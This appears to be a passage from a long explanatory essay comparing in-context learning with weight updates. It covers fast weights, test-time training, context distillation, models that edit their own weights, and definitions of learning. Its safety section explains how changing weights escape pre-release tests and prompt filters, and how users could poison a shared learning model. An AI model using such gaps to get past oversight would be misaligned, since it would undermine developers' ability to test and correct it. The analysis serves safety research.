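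Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history in context beats systems built to manage memory, but their figures are more mixed. With GPT-5.4, a memory system called Mem0 gained 20.2%, against 20.1% for the full history, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with a notepad than without one. On the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, Mem0 leads by 22.4% to 18.9%. The leaderboard also lists GPT-5.4 with a notepad at 15.6%, twice the figure in the paper, so small differences between the systems mean little. The newest models listed, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, are well behind the current ones.

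Agents make more progress when they have more time. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) gave five models at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, such as writing large machine-checked proofs or improving a big codebase. The agents could run their own tests and submit work to a hidden judge for feedback. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far followed a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

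Here t is the time spent, S_max the ceiling, t_mid the time needed to reach half of it, and β the steepness. If β were 1, an agent would reach two thirds of its ceiling after twice t_mid and 80% after four times t_mid. Progress on individual tasks was much less regular, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs. The same kind of curve fitted runs of up to 72 hours.

A best score can never fall, so some of this improvement could come from making more attempts. But a continuous run did better than a series of fresh starts, which means the agents gained something from accumulated experience. A longer context window also helped them retain it. Among models released since September 2025, the speed of this learning doubled about every three months. *EdgeBench* therefore gives better grounds for optimism about learning at inference than the other benchmarks do. It doesn't show whether the agents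 formed new concepts or became better at applying familiar ones to a particular task.

### The mathematics of October and November 2026

Byrnes also supported his argument by writing that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had produced impressive results but no useful new conceptual frames. Two much larger results have appeared since.

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. In November, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but said that "Claude far outpaced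 me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

These results rule out a strong reading of Byrnes's remark, that models can only recombine what people have already worked out. No training text contained either proof, so the models had to find the decisive steps while they worked. The results also show that written steps can build on one another across a very long text. The first version of the Riemann proof had 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Even at one token per line, that is 17 times the million-token limit on what Claude's current models can take into account at once. Lean makes it easier to build on earlier steps, because anyone can cite a proved lemma without going through its proof again. Byrnes had already pointed to proof checkers as a difference between AI mathematics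 and human mathematics, which people did without them for most of its history.

It is harder to say whether either result needed a new conceptual frame. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the announcement. This suggests specialists could understand the central idea in terms they already had, though they can also learn new ideas quickly. An unexpected combination of known methods can solve a famous problem, and Byrnes's argument allows for that.

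Discovery also differs from learning a subject. The models had learned complexity theory and number theory in training, so their weights already held the concepts used to state the two problems. The model in Byrnes's experiment would have none of the concepts it needed. A somewhat closer test is now possible because Claude Fable 5.2's knowledge cutoff came before both proofs, so neither is in its weights. Researchers could give it one of the simpler refutations to read and see whether it can apply the idea to a problem the text doesn't mention. It would still start with far more knowledge of the surrounding theory than Byrnes's model would have of linear algebra.

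## Systems that change their weights while in use

Byrnes argues that only real changes to a model's weights can build new understanding. Some systems change their weights, or something that works like weights, while in use, and they don't fit neatly into either gradient training or in-context learning.

The usual contrast between gradient training and in-context learning combines four differences: what changes, by what rule, when, and for how long. The first two rows of the table describe these two methods, and the other rows describe systems that mix their properties or have new ones.

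| System | What changes | By what rule | When | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Weights | Gradient steps | Before use | Until later training disturbs it |
| In-context learning | Activations | Forward pass | While reading | Until the text leaves the context |
| Linear attention | A matrix of activations | Fixed formula | At every token | Until the text ends |
| Test-time training | Some of the weights | Gradient steps | While reading | Often until the document ends |
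| Context distillation | Weights or an add-on | Gradient steps | Once a prompt or document is available | As long as someone keeps the result |
| Generated add-ons | Added weights | Forward pass of a second network | When a document arrives | As long as someone keeps the add-on |
| Fast-Slow Training | Weights and a prompt | Gradients for the weights, written feedback for the prompt | During training | Lasting |
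| Sleep | Weights, some newly activated | Distillation and reinforcement learning | Between periods of use | Lasting |
| Self-rewriting | Weights | Code written by the model | Between tasks | Until someone undoes it |

The survey *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models* (2026) sorts methods that store memories in weights by which part of the network holds the memory and whether the memory forms before or during use. It leaves out the ordinary key-value cache because the cache is a by-product of reading, with no separate procedure to create it.

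### Fast weights

In linear attention, a layer keeps a matrix W, which starts at zero. Each token with key k and value v adds to it, and a later token reads from it with a query q:

W ← W + vkᵀ, and output = Wq

Suppose each value is a single number, so W has one row. One token stores the value 3 under the key (1, 0), and the next stores 5 under (0, 1). W is now (3, 5), and the query (1, 0) returns 3.

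If a third token then gives the key (1, 0) a new value of 4, W becomes (7, 5) and the same query returns 7, the sum of the old value and the new one. The delta rule avoids this by first subtracting what the matrix already returns for the key:

W ← W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ

With β = 1, the difference is 4 − 3 = 1, so W becomes (4, 5) and the query returns 4. This update is a gradient step of size β on the squared error ½|v − Wk|². The model therefore takes a gradient step on this small matrix at every token, while its trained weights stay the same.

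Researchers call W fast weights, and they call the trained weights that produce the keys and values slow weights. W multiplies incoming vectors, as weights do, but the model computes W from the text and discards it afterwards, so by the usual definition it consists of activations. W has a fixed size, whereas a key-value cache grows with the text. A matrix with two columns, for example, can keep only two keys fully separate.

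*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the division into weights and activations with a scale of update frequency. A component's update frequency is the number of times it changes while the slowest component changes once. If the slow weights change once per text of L tokens and the fast weights change once per token, the fast weights have a frequency of L. Attention is at one end of the scale, with an infinite frequency, and the feed-forward layers of a finished model are at the other, with a frequency of zero.

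### Test-time training

Test-time training changes some of a model's actual weights by gradient steps during inference. Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, tried a simple form of it, called dynamic evaluation, on existing models:

1. The model predicts the next 128 tokens of a book from the 2,048 tokens before them, and the software records the loss.
2. The software takes one gradient step on that loss, changing only the output matrices of the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network.
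3. The process repeats to the end of the book, and then the software restores the original weights.

Changing Qwen3-1.7B's weights during use lowered its average loss on 20 books from 3.093 to 2.922, which means the actual next token became about 19% more probable on average. Letting the model read up to 32,000 tokens at once without changing its weights only lowered the loss to 3.091.

However, the updates did not let the model look up details in a document. On eight benchmarks, keeping only the last part of a document in the context lowered accuracy by 6 to 50 points, and updating the weights on the whole document first recovered none of the loss. Saka concludes that the gradient steps adapt the model to a document's style and vocabulary, while attention can copy particular details from it.

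Models that already use linear attention in most of their layers gained less than 1%. Saka's explanation is that their fast weights already do the adapting that the gradient step would add. This fits the mathematics of the delta rule, but the models being compared differ in more than their attention. For example, the Qwen3.5 models with linear attention also process images, unlike the Qwen3 models.

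Developers can also train a model in advance to make good use of its own updates. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes Titans, a Google design with a separate memory network whose weights change by a small gradient step when the input is surprising. Ordinary training beforehand shapes what the network stores and how quickly it forgets. After fine-tuning, Titans scored above 90% on a test that required combining facts scattered over a million tokens. The largest version had only 760 million weights.

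*Learning Long Context at Inference* reports that Tandon, Dalal and colleagues applied a related method to a transformer with 3 billion weights. The model attends to a fixed-size window of text and learns from earlier text by updating its weights. Saka notes that better retrieval has been reported for models trained to make such updates, but only after training on tens of billions of tokens.

Changing weights for each user also makes a model more expensive to run. A company normally saves money by processing many users' requests together, which it can do because they all share one set of weights. With separate weights for every user, it would lose much of that saving.

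### Context distillation

Context distillation trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one. In the Varga example, engineers would put the sentence about the office manager in the prompt, ask the model many questions and record its answers. They would then train a copy to give the same answers without the sentence. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, write the aim as finding new weights θ′ that minimise

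KL( P(y | x, c; θ) ‖ P(y | x; θ′) )

averaged over questions x, where c is the context and y the answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the model with the prompt gives "Varga" a probability of 0.9, and the model without it gives 0.01. Treating all other answers as one, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.99), or about 3.8. If training raises the second probability to 0.8, the divergence falls to about 0.04.

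The questions need to be varied, because training on a single question could teach the model to answer that question and little else. With varied questions, the training data already include inferences from the context, much as Lampinen and colleagues' expanded datasets do.

Saka compared distillation with training directly on the text. After next-token training on statements of facts, a model recalled 30% of them in a chat, compared with 80% when they were in its prompt. The training also lowered its score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, by 36 to 38 points. In the distillation test, two models had to apply a rule about sets of three whole numbers. They scored 0.84 and 0.88 with the rule in the prompt. After distillation into a LoRA add-on, they scored 0.83 and 0.88 without the rule in the prompt, and their GSM8K scores did not change. A rule is easier to turn into practice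 examples than an isolated fact, so the choice of task may explain part of the difference between the two methods' results.

### Weights generated from a document

Distillation is too slow to repeat for every document a user opens. Charakorn and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce the weight changes directly. Their system, Doc-to-LoRA, runs a document through the frozen language model and passes the activations from each layer to the hypernetwork, which generates a LoRA add-on in a single forward pass. The model can then answer questions about the document without having it in the context.

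The developers train the hypernetwork in advance, by gradient descent on the distillation loss over a huge number of documents and questions, so it can process a new document without computing gradients. In-context learning arises in much the same way, since pretraining slowly produces a procedure that the model then runs in a forward pass. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes a hypernetwork's own weights as slow weights that learn to produce fast ones. Its hypernetwork generates several different weight changes for the same input. In the paper's experiments, sampling answers from the resulting models works about as well as taking more samples from one fixed model, and often better.

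On SQuAD, a test of questions about short passages, Doc-to-LoRA reached 82.5% of the score the same model got with the passage in its context. Creating the add-on took less than a second, compared with more than 100 seconds for ordinary distillation. On a smaller sample, distillation with 100 generated questions took over ten minutes per passage and reached 65%, compared with 86.6% for Doc-to-LoRA. Distilling on the exact test question reached 98.8%, but in practice nobody knows the question in advance.

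For a long document, Doc-to-LoRA splits the text into chunks, generates an add-on of rank 8 for each, and joins the add-ons, so five chunks give a rank of 40. In one test, a four-digit number was hidden in a long distracting text. Doc-to-LoRA had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, but it stored the number almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens, five times the length of the model's context window.

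Charakorn and colleagues suspect that the hypernetwork learned a bias toward treating every later question as one about the stored document. Combining documents is also difficult. According to *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs* (2026), merging N separate add-ons weakens the signal roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so with 100 documents it falls to about a tenth. That paper's generator reads a continuing series of conversations instead of one fixed document.

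Other researchers are extending the approach to larger models. *Internalizer* (2026) describes a hypernetwork for very large language models. Developers can reuse most of the hypernetwork when they switch to a new base model. Hernández-Lobato has proposed a related method that generates some of a model's weights from live data.

### Learning at several speeds

A system can also divide what it learns between its context and its weights. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues presented one way to do this, Fast-Slow Training, in *Learning, Fast and Slow* at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Reinforcement learning updates the model's weights while a separate process uses written feedback to improve the prompt. "Fast weights" is their name for the prompt, although it is ordinary text, unrelated to the matrices in linear attention.

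The prompt absorbs details of the current task, so the weights can change less. Fast-Slow Training needed as little as a third of the data used by reinforcement learning alone, and it reached a higher final level of performance. The trained models' outputs also stayed closer to the original model's, with up to 70% less KL divergence, and the models forgot less. When the type of task changed during training, the method kept learning each new task, while reinforcement learning alone stalled. Part of the advantage probably comes from using written feedback, which can explain what went wrong, instead of only a reward score.

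Google has been working on models whose parts update at more than two speeds. Behrouz and colleagues build on an earlier design called Hope, in which a series of feed-forward blocks update at different intervals. For example, three blocks might update every 500, 5,000 and 50,000 tokens. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes an experiment in which models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang from their input. With in-context learning alone, learning Kalamang badly damaged the models' ability to translate Manchu. A version with three update speeds kept almost all of its original ability in both languages.

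Updating more slowly postpones forgetting but doesn't prevent it, because new knowledge still has to fit into the same weights. On 27 October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* announced a method that adds periods in which the model takes in little or no new input. In the first stage, the system activates unused weights in a slower block and trains them to reproduce what a faster block has learned. It then deactivates some of the faster block's weights and replaces them with new ones. In the second stage, called dreaming, the model uses reinforcement learning to generate its own practice data, emphasizing recently added knowledge.

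Behrouz and colleagues report benefits in tests of factual learning, few-shot learning, long contexts and continual learning. They argue that a continual learner has periods of activity and sleep rather than separate training and testing periods. But most of the lasting changes still come from gradients, so the framework mainly changes when training happens. Bing Liu, a specialist in continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the earlier design was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Unlike a person, who learns from whatever happens, that design still needed people to prepare its training data.

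### A model that edits its own weights

In all of these systems, lasting changes to the weights still depend on gradients, either directly or to train the network that generates the changes. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT showed that a language model can also edit weights by reasoning about them. They gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Astra found a direction in the activations linked to the repetition and weakened that direction. This raised the small model's score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, from 7.9% to 48.1%.

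*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5, and the result rose from 6.7% to 58.1%. Claude used a simpler method, however. Its edits changed the scores of the possible next tokens, partly in a way that works like raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of token more random. That part alone raised the result to about 21%. The small model could already solve many of the problems and mostly needed to stop repeating itself.

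*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* had Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, edit its own weights. The model received its weights and its graded answers to 256 practice problems in mathematics. It could run code 200 times to inspect and change the weights, and run itself 20 times to examine its activations or compare its answers to the same problems with and without an edit. The software blocked gradients and optimisers. It also blocked changes to the output layer and edits that only rescaled a whole matrix, which ruled out the temperature shortcut.

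In the main series of eight sessions, the software tested any edit the model had kept on 256 problems that it couldn't see. The model then chose whether to submit the edit. It submitted three and withdrew from the other five sessions. The researchers tested each submitted edit on 490 new problems, with eight answers per problem:

| Session | Edit | Accuracy (57.2% without an edit) |
|---|---|---|
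| 1 | Raised a bias by 3 in 7 linear-attention layers | 57.8% |
| 2 | Changed the last layer's output along one measured direction | 61.3% |
| 8 | Raised the same kind of bias by 0.5 in all 48 linear-attention layers | 63.8% |

The first improvement could easily be due to chance, but the other two are statistically strong. With the edit from session 8, the model gained 439 correct answers out of 3,920 and lost 182, a net gain of 6.6 percentage points. According to the explanation the model generated, this lasting change to the slow weights makes the fast weights in the linear-attention layers forget faster, so long reasoning is less likely to get stuck.

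Most of the improvement probably came from the model finishing more answers. The share of answers that hit the token limit fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, and there is no evidence that the model learned new mathematics. A higher token limit might have produced some of the same gain.

The paper also emphasises that accuracy rose over the eight sessions and never fell. But every session started from the original weights, and each edit replaced the previous one instead of building on it. The sessions differed only in their random seed, so their order was arbitrary. Three different scores come out in rising order one time in six by chance. The experiment therefore shows that a model can improve itself once, but not that it can keep doing so.

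Smaller models in the same family failed. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, the 4-billion-weight model made edits that broke it, then withdrew them, and the 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

In another test, the researchers copied the 27-billion-weight model and replaced eight rows of one matrix in the copy with noise. The copy then solved none of the problems. The intact model traced the fault to the right matrix and limited that matrix's extreme values, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The repair worked better on image tasks, where accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model. This is strong evidence that the model could diagnose a fault in its weights, although a working copy did the reasoning.

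A model that rewrites itself can change lastingly without gradient training. During a session, it learns from test results in its context while the weights it reasons with stay fixed. The code it writes then turns what it has learned into a change that outlasts the context. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial case, in which the model wrote its own training data and instructions but gradient updates still changed its weights.

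### What changes for safety testing

Safety tests before release examine one set of weights. If testers try 3,000 conversations that resemble real use and find no dangerous behaviour, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure about 95% of the time. That limit on the failure rate no longer applies once the weights change. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos that "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore", according to the publication Transformer.

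A lasting change to the weights can affect every later conversation, including those with other users if they share the weights. A prompt can also change a model's behaviour, and testers can't try every prompt, but a prompt affects only its own conversation, and removing it restores the model that the testers examined. Dherin and colleagues' theorem describes the effect of a context on a single token as a temporary change to the weights.

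How long a change lasts therefore matters more for safety than whether a gradient produced it. When a system restores its original weights after each document, testers can examine those weights and then test the update procedure on many kinds of document, including hostile ones. Add-on weights generated from a document need similar checks. They also create a monitoring gap, because a filter that checks only the prompt misses a harmful document that the system has already turned into weights.

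Charakorn and colleagues suggest distilling safety instructions into the weights, since a model otherwise has to process them in every conversation. This would save space in the context, but later weight updates could weaken the instructions without anyone noticing. Instructions in the prompt stay the same in every conversation, even if the model doesn't always follow them.

Weight updates can harm skills and behavior they were not meant to change. Saka's fact training harmed mathematical reasoning, and in Betley and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment, models became hostile after narrow fine-tuning. Testing only the skill that an update is meant to improve will often miss such effects. In the self-rewriting experiment, the check before submission covered only mathematics, so it could not have detected whether an edit made the model more willing to help with a crime.

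*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* recommends testing every version a model makes of itself for safety and having a person confirm it before use. Each edit is a short program, so people can read it and undo it, though reading it may not reveal its effects. For example, "add 0.5 to this bias in 48 layers" is easy to understand, but only tests can show how it changes the model's behaviour.

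Such testing is practical for one shared model that changes once a month. If a company kept separate weights for 10,000 customers and updated them every night, it would have 10,000 new models to test each day. Automated tests, quick ways to restore an earlier version, and limits on which weights can change would help. Even then, a fault may be hard to trace. Liu told Transformer that systems with several learning processes running at once can become "really hard to control", because nobody knows which process caused a mistake.

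Users could also manipulate a model that learns from them. With fixed weights, a user who rewards racist answers cannot change the answers everyone else gets. If a shared model learned from every conversation, its developers would need some way to decide whose feedback to trust.

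## Whether in-context learning counts as learning

A common objection to counting ordinary in-context learning as learning is that the model's weights don't change. Whether the objection is right depends partly on how learning is defined, and researchers don't agree on a definition. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, cite a list of more than 50 definitions from psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and computer science. Most of the dispute about language models involves four kinds of definition.

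### Four definitions

The broadest kind of definition treats learning as an effect of experience on behaviour. *What is learning?* (De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors, 2013) defines it as changes in an organism's behaviour that result from regularities in its environment. A regularity is anything more than a single stimulus at a single moment. Getting used to a loud bang that recurs every minute is therefore learning, but jumping at a single bang is not. *Learning in Individual Organisms, Genes, Machines, and Groups* (De Houwer and Hughes, 2023) extends the definition to machines.

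Gradient training and in-context learning both meet this definition. When Gao and Gao swapped the labels "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, the model's answer reversed. De Houwer and colleagues ask for this kind of evidence, in which an experimenter changes one regularity, keeps everything else constant and checks whether behaviour changes. A single sentence about Ilse Varga also counts, because it pairs a name with a job. Similarly, De Houwer and colleagues describe a person who becomes afraid of a light after hearing that a shock will follow it. The warning has this effect only because of the person's earlier experience with language, and pretraining gives a model something comparable. But if the word "hospital" merely makes "nurse" more probable, a single stimulus causes the effect, so it isn't learning, even though Olsson and colleagues' broad sense of in-context learning would include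 it.

Many textbooks also require the change to last. De Houwer and colleagues quote one that defines learning as an enduring change in the mechanisms of behaviour. Experiments on rats help to explain why. In 1930, Tolman and Honzik let rats explore a maze with no food in it. Exploring had no visible effect on the rats' behaviour at the time, but it helped them learn where the food was once the experimenters put some in, so some change in the rats must have lasted until then.

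Gradient training usually meets this requirement, though later training can undo the change, as it did for most of the facts O'Neill and colleagues invented. In-context learning lasts only as long as the context. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) calls it "ephemeral and memoryless", in contrast to continual learning, which updates the parameters. It is memoryless only between contexts, because within a context the key-value cache stores information from the earlier text.

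Computer scientists often define learning as success on new cases. In the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, a learner sees labelled examples from some distribution and settles on a rule h. It has learned if

Pr[error(h) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

where error(h) is the share of new cases from the same distribution that the rule gets wrong. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of the samples that a learner might receive must lead it to a rule that is right at least 90% of the time. The learner may need more examples for smaller values of ε and δ, but the guarantee has to hold whatever the distribution is.

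This definition doesn't depend on weights or on how long the rule lasts, so gradient training and in-context learning can each meet it on some tasks and fail on others. On linear rules, Akyürek and colleagues' larger transformers did as well as least squares, which is about as well as any learner could do. But a real model can't meet the definition for every ε, because its context window limits the number of examples.

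In everyday use, learning means acquiring something one did not already have. Lövdén and colleagues quote the Oxford Languages definition, "the acquisition of knowledge or skills through study, experience, or being taught". This definition is easy to apply to facts. A model has no information about Varga until someone puts it in the training data or the prompt, so training and prompting both supply something new, though a prompt does so only temporarily.

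It is harder to judge whether a model learns skills in context. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) describes in-context learning as identifying a latent task, which suggests that the model chooses among things it can already do. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) reserves the term "true" in-context learning for success on a task that was not among the pretraining tasks. Task learning can meet that standard, unlike task recognition.

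Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) found in *Memorization in In-Context Learning* that examples in a prompt often bring out memorised training data. When adding examples improved performance, performance was very strongly correlated with memorisation. Memorisation could explain some successes on public benchmarks, but it can't explain how a model learns which sentences are "foo" when researchers have just invented the label. Gradient training can also fail to meet this definition, since a little reinforcement learning may only select among skills that a model already has.

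The definition becomes useless if "already have" is read too broadly. In a sense, a transformer that can fit any straight line to the examples in its prompt already has every straight line. By the same reasoning, an untrained network already has every function that training could give it, so no learner would ever acquire anything.

### The argument from unchanged weights

The objection to in-context learning can be set out as follows:

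1. Learning requires a lasting change in the learner.
2. In-context learning does not change the model's weights.
3. Therefore, the model learns nothing from its context.

The statement about weights is true by definition. But the conclusion also requires the premise that only a change in the weights could be a lasting change in the learner. Three hard cases test these premises.

If a woman with severe amnesia took up an unfamiliar board game, beat her teacher within an hour, and the next morning didn't recognise the board and played like a beginner, we would naturally say that she had learned the game and then forgotten it. Nobody can forget what they never learned. A defender of the argument could reply that an hour is long enough, since some definitions of learning ask only for a "relatively enduring" change, but conversations with a model can last longer than an hour. The case shows less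 about where the change has to occur than about how long it has to last, because an hour of play may well have altered connections in the woman's brain, which would be closer to a change in a model's weights.

Suppose a company never closes a conversation. On the first day, a user teaches the model an invented card game, and ten years later the model still plays it well because the explanation and its cached keys and values are still stored. The model's behaviour has changed for longer than most fine-tuned models stay in service, without any change to its weights.

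The cache is part of the running system but not part of the file of weights, so whether a change to the cache is a change to the learner depends on which of the two we call the learner. There is some reason to treat the cache as a record outside the model, because the software could delete it and rebuild it from the text, much as the woman with amnesia could reread the rules every morning. On the other hand, weights do nothing until a computer runs them, and a running model always has activations. Lövdén and colleagues warn that defining learning as a change in connection weights may be too narrow for a concept that many disciplines share.

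In the remaining case, on Monday engineers fine-tune a model on the fact about Varga. The model answers correctly all week, until they restore the old weights on Friday. If learning requires a permanent change, then whether the model learned anything on Monday depends on whether the engineers restore the weights on Friday. It makes more sense to say that the model learned the fact and then lost it. Saka's dynamic evaluation restores the original weights after each book, so it raises the same problem for anyone who counts every gradient update as learning but also requires learning to last.

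A lasting change in the weights isn't sufficient for learning. Overwriting part of a weight matrix with noise changes a model until someone restores the weights, but the model has learned nothing, just as a person learns nothing from a brain injury.

The argument does support a narrower conclusion, that in-context learning leaves nothing in the model once the context is gone. This limit on how long a model keeps what it has learned matters a great deal for continual learning, but it doesn't show that the model learned nothing.

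### De Wynter's formal argument and experiments

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, is the most direct study of the question. It argues formally that PAC learning places no limits on how a learner works, so we can treat the model, the instruction and the examples together as a learner that takes a new input and returns a label. If its error on new inputs is low enough, often enough, it has learned. Wies, Levine and Shashua had already developed a PAC framework for learning from prompts in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023).

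This argument shows that in-context learning can meet the definition, but only experiments can show whether it does so on a given task. The result also depends on which definition is used. De Wynter considers several theories of learning but leaves out those that require a learner to store knowledge and retrieve it after any length of time, because in-context learning doesn't do this.

The experiments covered nine tasks and four models: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. The inputs were mostly artificial strings, mazes and graphs, so that the models had to rely more on the prompt than on what they already knew. Prompts contained up to 100 examples, and each model made 1.89 million predictions. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled about 5% of the data, so a model that had fully learned a task would score about 95%. Eight tasks had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score 50%.

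For each task, the table gives the highest average accuracy across the models, the highest accuracy of any single model, and the accuracy of the best simple baseline. The baselines were a decision tree, a small neural network and nearest neighbours, which labels a new case by its resemblance to stored examples.

| Task | Average across models | Best single model | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
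| Does a binary string have an even number of zeros? | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Does a string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 96% | 87% |
| Is one part of a string the reverse of the other? | 61% | 77% | 72% |
| Do these operations on a stack of symbols give this result? | 73% | 92% | 72% |
| Is a vending machine's final balance correct? | 81% | 94% | 84% |
| Do these moves join two parts of a path through a maze? | 77% | 83% | not tested |
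| Do these moves solve a maze? | 63% | 70% | not tested |
| Does a path visit every point of a graph exactly once? | 89% | 93% | not tested |
| What is the vending machine's final balance? | 16% | 20% | not tested |

More examples generally helped. In seven of the nine tasks, average accuracy peaked with 50 or 100 examples. The differences between models and between prompt styles also shrank. With enough examples, prompts with random words as instructions did about as well as prompts with sensible instructions, so the models must have been learning the task from the examples.

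However, part of the improvement came from learning the answer format. On the task of joining two parts of a path, when prompts had examples but no instruction, the models scored 9% with two examples and 77% with 100. The 9% is far below the 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question because de Wynter counted answers in an unusable format as wrong. Only the rise above 50% is clear evidence that the models learned something about mazes.

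Another result is hard to explain if the model learned the rule from the examples. GPT-4o's average accuracy was at least as high when every example in its prompt had the answer "no". Those examples fit the rule "always answer no" as well as the correct rule, so the model must have relied on its instructions or prior knowledge in many of those runs.

The simple baselines beat the models' average on three of the five tasks where de Wynter tested them, while the best single model beat the baseline on four. The baselines had the advantage of training on 2,000 examples, while the prompts held at most 100, but the language models had the advantage of pretraining. Pretraining was essential. When de Wynter ran a small model with random weights on five of the tasks, it produced gibberish and scored zero however many examples the prompt contained.

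Accuracy fell when the test cases came from a different distribution from the examples. In most tasks this meant longer or more complex inputs. In the task of searching a string for "abcabb", the average string grew from 40 characters to 179. Accuracy fell most steeply for prompts that asked for a chain of thought, on average more than three times as steeply as for prompts with examples alone. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning but not a robust one, because it picks up regularities of the particular examples in the prompt.

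That verdict relies on a stricter test than the standard PAC framework, which tests a learner on the distribution its examples came from. De Wynter requires the learner to succeed on any other distribution as well. Suppose that all the examples are shorter than 50 characters. The rules "an even number of zeros" and "an even number of zeros, or any string longer than 50 characters" then fit them equally well. No learner can use the examples to choose between these rules, so its success on longer strings depends on its inductive bias. The baselines, which learned by ordinary training, also got worse on changed distributions in every task except counting zeros, so this weakness doesn't separate in-context learning from other kinds of learning.

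All four models are several generations old, and none is a reasoning model. De Wynter expects reasoning models to do better but to remain inconsistent across tasks and sensitive to changes in distribution.

### The reply that the model only conditions on its input

Another objection, which applies however long learning lasts, is that examples don't change the function a model computes. A trained model computes P(y | examples, x; θ) with θ fixed, so new examples only change the input. On this view, a language model doesn't learn from examples in its input, just as a calculator doesn't learn when someone types in new numbers. Theoretical work often describes models in these terms. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026), for example, treats pretraining as learning a conditional predictor for data from a range of tasks.

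The description is correct, but it also fits an ideal Bayesian learner, such as the forecaster who starts out regarding every bias of a coin as equally likely. After h heads and t tails, that forecaster's probability of another head is

(h + 1) / (h + t + 2)

The formula never changes, and the forecaster only conditions on the tosses. But if conditioning on data ruled out learning, a learner that made the best possible use of its evidence would learn nothing. So the fact that a system is conditioning doesn't imply that it isn't learning. This holds even if language models aren't ideal Bayesians.

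Gradient training is also a fixed function from a dataset to a set of predictions, once the starting weights, the order of the data and any random choices are set. Nearest neighbours is an even closer parallel to in-context learning. Textbooks count it as a learning algorithm, although it has no weights to adjust and only stores its examples and compares each new case with them.

Conditioning still isn't enough for learning, as the calculator shows. Entering 2 + 2 doesn't make a calculator better at 3 + 3, whereas examples of a task can make a language model better at further cases of it. A correct description of a computation at one level doesn't settle what the computation achieves. Millière and Buckner warn against a related mistake, the redescription fallacy, in which someone infers that a model can only predict tokens because it was trained to predict them.

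### Which disagreements are about words

A dispute is verbal if both sides expect the same results from every experiment. One person might say that a model learned Varga's name from a prompt and then forgot it, and another that it never learned the name. If both expect the model to answer correctly during the conversation and wrongly afterwards, no test can settle their disagreement. Whether the cache is part of the learner and whether conditioning deserves the name "learning" are also verbal questions. Millière and Buckner point out that people who leave psychological terms undefined risk talking past one another. For most purposes it is enough to state what changed, how long it lasted and which new cases it helped with.

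Other disagreements are empirical. People who agree on every definition can still disagree about how well a model will do on inputs longer than its examples, how many more examples it needs than a fine-tuned model, or how much of in-context learning is recall of training data. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) investigates the last question with Pythia, a family of models that includes versions saved at many points during training.

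Whether a model can gain a new ability from its context depends partly on what counts as new. Researchers might count a task as new if it does not appear in the pretraining data and the model can't do it without examples. They can then measure how well the model does the task with examples. Byrnes's prediction about linear algebra concerns an ability of this kind. It is a prediction about performance, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone calls the process "learning".

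## Which human cognitive processes the two kinds of learning are compared to

Anthropic's name for the context window, "working memory", belongs to one of at least six comparisons between language models and people. Each comparison pairs gradient training, or the weights it produces, with one human process and in-context learning with another:

| Field | Gradient training and weights | In-context learning and context |
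|---|---|---|
| Memory research | Long-term memory | Working memory |
| Intelligence testing | Crystallised intelligence | Fluid intelligence |
| Category learning | Procedural system | Rule-based system |
| Neuroscience | Slow learning in the cortex | Memory of single episodes |
| Biology | Evolution | Learning within a lifetime |
| Neurology | The old memories of a person with amnesia | What that person can keep in mind for now |

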